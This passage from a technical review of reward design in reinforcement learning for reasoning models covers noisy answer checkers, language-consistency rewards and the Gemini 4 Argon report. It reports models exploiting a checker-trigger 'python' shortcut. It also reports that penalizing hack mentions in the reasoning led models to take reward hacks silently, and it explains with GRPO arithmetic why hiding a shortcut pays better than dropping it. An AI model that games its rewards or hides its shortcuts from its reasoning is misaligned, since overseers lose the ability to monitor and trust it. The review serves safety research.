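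Huang and colleagues avoided this with a version of xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing reasoning. Its rewards stayed close to the true ones throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict. But resistance to tricks doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Gupta and Joshi report that when xVerify's developers used it as a reward, it gained only 0.8 points over Math-Verify.

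Another approach keeps the checker and corrects its rewards mathematically. If developers know both error rates, they can replace each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{false positive rate}}{J}.$$

With the earlier error rates of 10% and 30%, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.5 and a reward of 0 to about −0.17. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel the correction, so developers have to apply it after normalising. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also presented at ICML 2026, estimates the error rates first and then corrects the training signal.

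Cai and colleagues' correction gained 10.8 points in an experiment with planted rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers, about as much as a second checker did. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, so some of the gain may come from faster progress in a run of fixed length. The correction also assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. It failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of it against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

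For those errors, Egashira and colleagues tried using the perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten rescued most of the runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then rewarded everything, so the models could still learn mathematics only from the steps with the perfect checker.

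Developers seldom have a perfect checker, and they can't tell from the training reward when they need one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers generally can't detect wrongly accepted answers from what they can observe during training. In their experiments, independently checking some of the responses reduced these errors and increased the number of correct answers.

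*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not, such as incomplete program tests. It warns that reinforcing accepted responses also reinforces those that were wrongly accepted. Rule-based mathematics checkers are more reliable when they accept an answer than when they reject one, so a method that uses only rejections would discard their most reliable verdicts.

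## Developers' reports on rewarding the language or wording of reasoning

An answer checker normally grades only the final answer, so the model can reason in any form that leads to an accepted result. Some developers also reward or penalise the language or wording of the reasoning. Most of the evidence about the effects comes from these developers' own reports of one or two training runs, usually not repeated with different random seeds.

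### DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded for correct answers and for using think tags, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model, which was pretrained on text in several languages, mostly English and Chinese. A correct answer earned the same reward whatever mixture of languages the model used, so the training did not discourage mixing them.

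For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}.$$

DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward, so reasoning entirely in the target language earned one extra point. A response with a tenth of its words in another language lost 0.1 of that point. As with a small format bonus, GRPO's scaling makes this loss matter most in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. A model could also raise its reward by padding, because ten foreign words lower the reward by 0.1 in a 100-word solution but by only 0.01 in a 1,000-word one.

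DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Without the reward, language mixing gradually got worse during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were comparable and the coding score was slightly lower. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower coding score because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The two runs diverged steadily, which is good evidence that the reward controls the language. The evidence that it hurts performance is weaker. The slight drop on one coding benchmark could be noise, and the effect might be different for R1 itself, which is nearly a hundred times larger. If the drop is real, the word count may be partly responsible, since a Chinese solution could lose reward for naming English programming functions.

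### Moving the reasoning into another language

In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) wanted models to reason entirely in German, Italian, Spanish or French, whereas DeepSeek wanted to stop a model from switching languages. SmolLM3-3B and OpenThinker3-7B originally reasoned only in English, even when the question was in one of those four languages. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model for each language on about 2.5 million translated examples, then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on 20,000 translated mathematics problems.

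The reward weighted accuracy at 1.0, language at 0.2, format at 0.1 and a repetition penalty at 0.3. A language-identification program scored the reasoning and the rest of the response separately, and the reasoning counted for 60% of the language score. The table shows average scores on six tests in the target language.

| Model and language | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Reasoning in the target language after fine-tuning |
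|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 96.5% |
| SmolLM3, Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 96.2% |
| SmolLM3, French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 95.8% |
| SmolLM3, Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 78.3% |
| OpenThinker3, Italian | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 | 92.0% |
| OpenThinker3, German | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 | 87.3% |
| OpenThinker3, French | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 80.9% |
| OpenThinker3, Spanish | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 | 72.5% |

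After reinforcement learning, all eight models reasoned entirely in the target language. The German and Italian models matched or beat their starting scores, while the Spanish and French ones ended 2.7 to 12.3 points lower.

After the language switch, the larger model, OpenThinker3, lost about 3 points in Italian, 4 in German, 15 in French and 21 in Spanish on the three mathematics and science tests. The German and Italian models made up for this on tests of reading and general knowledge, so their averages don't show that they had become worse at the kind of problem that most needs reasoning.

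Gurgurov and colleagues did not run the second stage without the language reward, so the reward's own effect is unknown. Fine-tuning had already caused most of the language switching and most of the losses. The table hints that the reward may have limited accuracy gains, though. For both models, the second stage added less accuracy in languages where less of the reasoning was in the target language after fine-tuning. OpenThinker3 gained 20.5 points in Italian, where little of the reasoning still had to switch, and 5.9 in Spanish, where more than a quarter did. Pressure to change language may have interfered with learning mathematics, or Spanish may have gained less for some other reason. The final models also had a system prompt at test time that the earlier ones lacked, which could explain some of the recovery.

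Wu and colleagues instead encouraged variety by naming a randomly chosen language in most prompts. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.6% on English questions from four tests, compared with 66.8% for a version that trained on the same multilingual questions but always answered in English. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 48.6% and 46.9%.

The largest difference for Qwen was on commonsense questions, where English-only training lowered the score from 77.1% to 75.5% and varied training raised it to 82.0%. On the hardest mathematics test, varied training's 3.2-point advantage amounted to four problems out of 125. These results suggest that requiring every rollout to use one language can lower performance, as DeepSeek also found.

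### Partial credit for right answers in the wrong form

When a developer scores several features of a response, the weights determine how much reward a correct answer still earns if its format is broken. The *ReasonXL* rules give the following totals, assuming that all the text is in the target language, nothing repeats, and a response without think tags gets no language credit for its reasoning.

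| Response | Accuracy | Language | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in a box, reasoning in tags | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Right answer in a box, no tags | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| Wrong answer in a box, reasoning in tags | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Right answer without a box, reasoning in tags | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A response loses 0.21 points if it omits the tags and 1.06 if it omits the box. The program reads the answer only from the box, so a right answer without a box scores slightly lower than a wrong answer with one. Partial credit works only for format errors that still let the program find the answer.

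A developer can also write the rule directly, for example by giving 1 to a right answer in the right form, 0.5 to a right answer in the wrong form and 0 to any wrong answer. In a group with one response of each kind, including a wrong answer in each form, GRPO's advantages are:

| Response | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage when any format error earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right form | +1.51 | +1.51 |
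| Right answer, wrong form | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Wrong answer, right form | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| Wrong answer, wrong form | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The last column is the harsh rule that Zeng and colleagues tested. Partial credit swaps the two middle rows, so the update reinforces the badly formatted right answer instead of the neatly formatted wrong one. Partial credit also gives no signal when every answer is wrong, so the model doesn't learn only the format on questions it can't solve.

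GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every answer in a group is correct and only one has a broken format, that answer still gets a large negative advantage, no matter how much partial credit it keeps. To protect such answers, a developer would have to stop dividing by the standard deviation or leave those groups out of training.

### The Gemini 4 Argon report

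Penalizing the content of a model's reasoning, rather than its language or layout, can make the model less likely to mention its reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed hacks fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

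Google's penalty applied to the content of the reasoning. A model can satisfy a tag rule like the ones for DeepSeek-R1 or Ring-Zero by closing its tags, whatever it writes between them. To avoid Google's penalty, a model had to stop writing about shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes a more detailed passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and "not part of any production model", and Google analysed it afterwards to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. In this passage, the 61% is the fall in how often hacking-related terms appeared. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common over the same training.

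The 61% fall makes more sense as a measure of vocabulary than of openly discussed shortcuts. Suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The silent ones would rise from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. If the openly discussed shortcuts had really fallen by 61%, to about 35, the final silent share of 36.4% would imply only 54 shortcuts in total, which contradicts the 26% rise.

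Vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of openness. If Google searched for particular terms to find reasoning that openly described a shortcut, it would have missed reasoning that described the same shortcut in milder words. Milder wording would also hide the shortcut from anyone who monitors the reasoning by searching for those terms, but it is different from leaving the shortcut out altogether.

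In a similar run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, which could happen in any run where shortcuts earn reward. One run of each kind can't show how large the effect would be in another model or with a stronger penalty.

### Why the wording changes more than the behaviour

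A calculation with GRPO shows how this could happen, although Google may have used a different algorithm. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a task's tests and loses 0.5 points for any mention of a shortcut that always passes them.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that passes | 1 | +0.90 |
| Shortcut without a mention | 1 | +0.90 |
| Shortcut with a mention | 0.5 | −0.30 |
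| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | −1.51 |

The silent shortcut gets the same reward as the honest success. The open shortcut gets −0.30, the same as the average of the two honest attempts, so the penalty does discourage it. But a model that often fails the task honestly can get more reward by leaving out the sentence that mentions the shortcut than by giving up the shortcut. Leaving it out is probably also easier to learn than solving the task.

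If every response in a group takes the shortcut, the reward depends only on whether a response mentions it, and the update reinforces a rare response that doesn't mention it as strongly as it would a rare format. The group has no response that avoids the shortcut, so the model learns only not to mention it.

The penalty would change behaviour more if the model had to work out the shortcut in writing before taking it, because suppressing the text would then also suppress the act. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that weaken this link between text and behaviour: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Base models that predict text better are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated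 data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this control than any other current model. Penalizing the wording of reasoning might therefore make a Gemini model more likely than others to take shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning, though nobody has shown that such penalties gave Gemini this control.

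Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A language reward is less likely to make a model hide a shortcut, because the model can describe it as openly in German as in English.

Developers can also change how a model reasons without scoring the reasoning. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507-Thinking, which tended to reason at length about simple factual questions. They started the reasoning in some rollouts with the first few tokens of another model's direct answer, and rewarded only the correctness of the final answer. The model learned to propose an answer first and reconsider it if necessary, because this led to more correct answers. Its SimpleQA score rose from 18.9% to 28.3%, compared with 23.6% under ordinary GRPO and 23.9% with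 a length penalty. Its AIME 2025 score stayed about the same.
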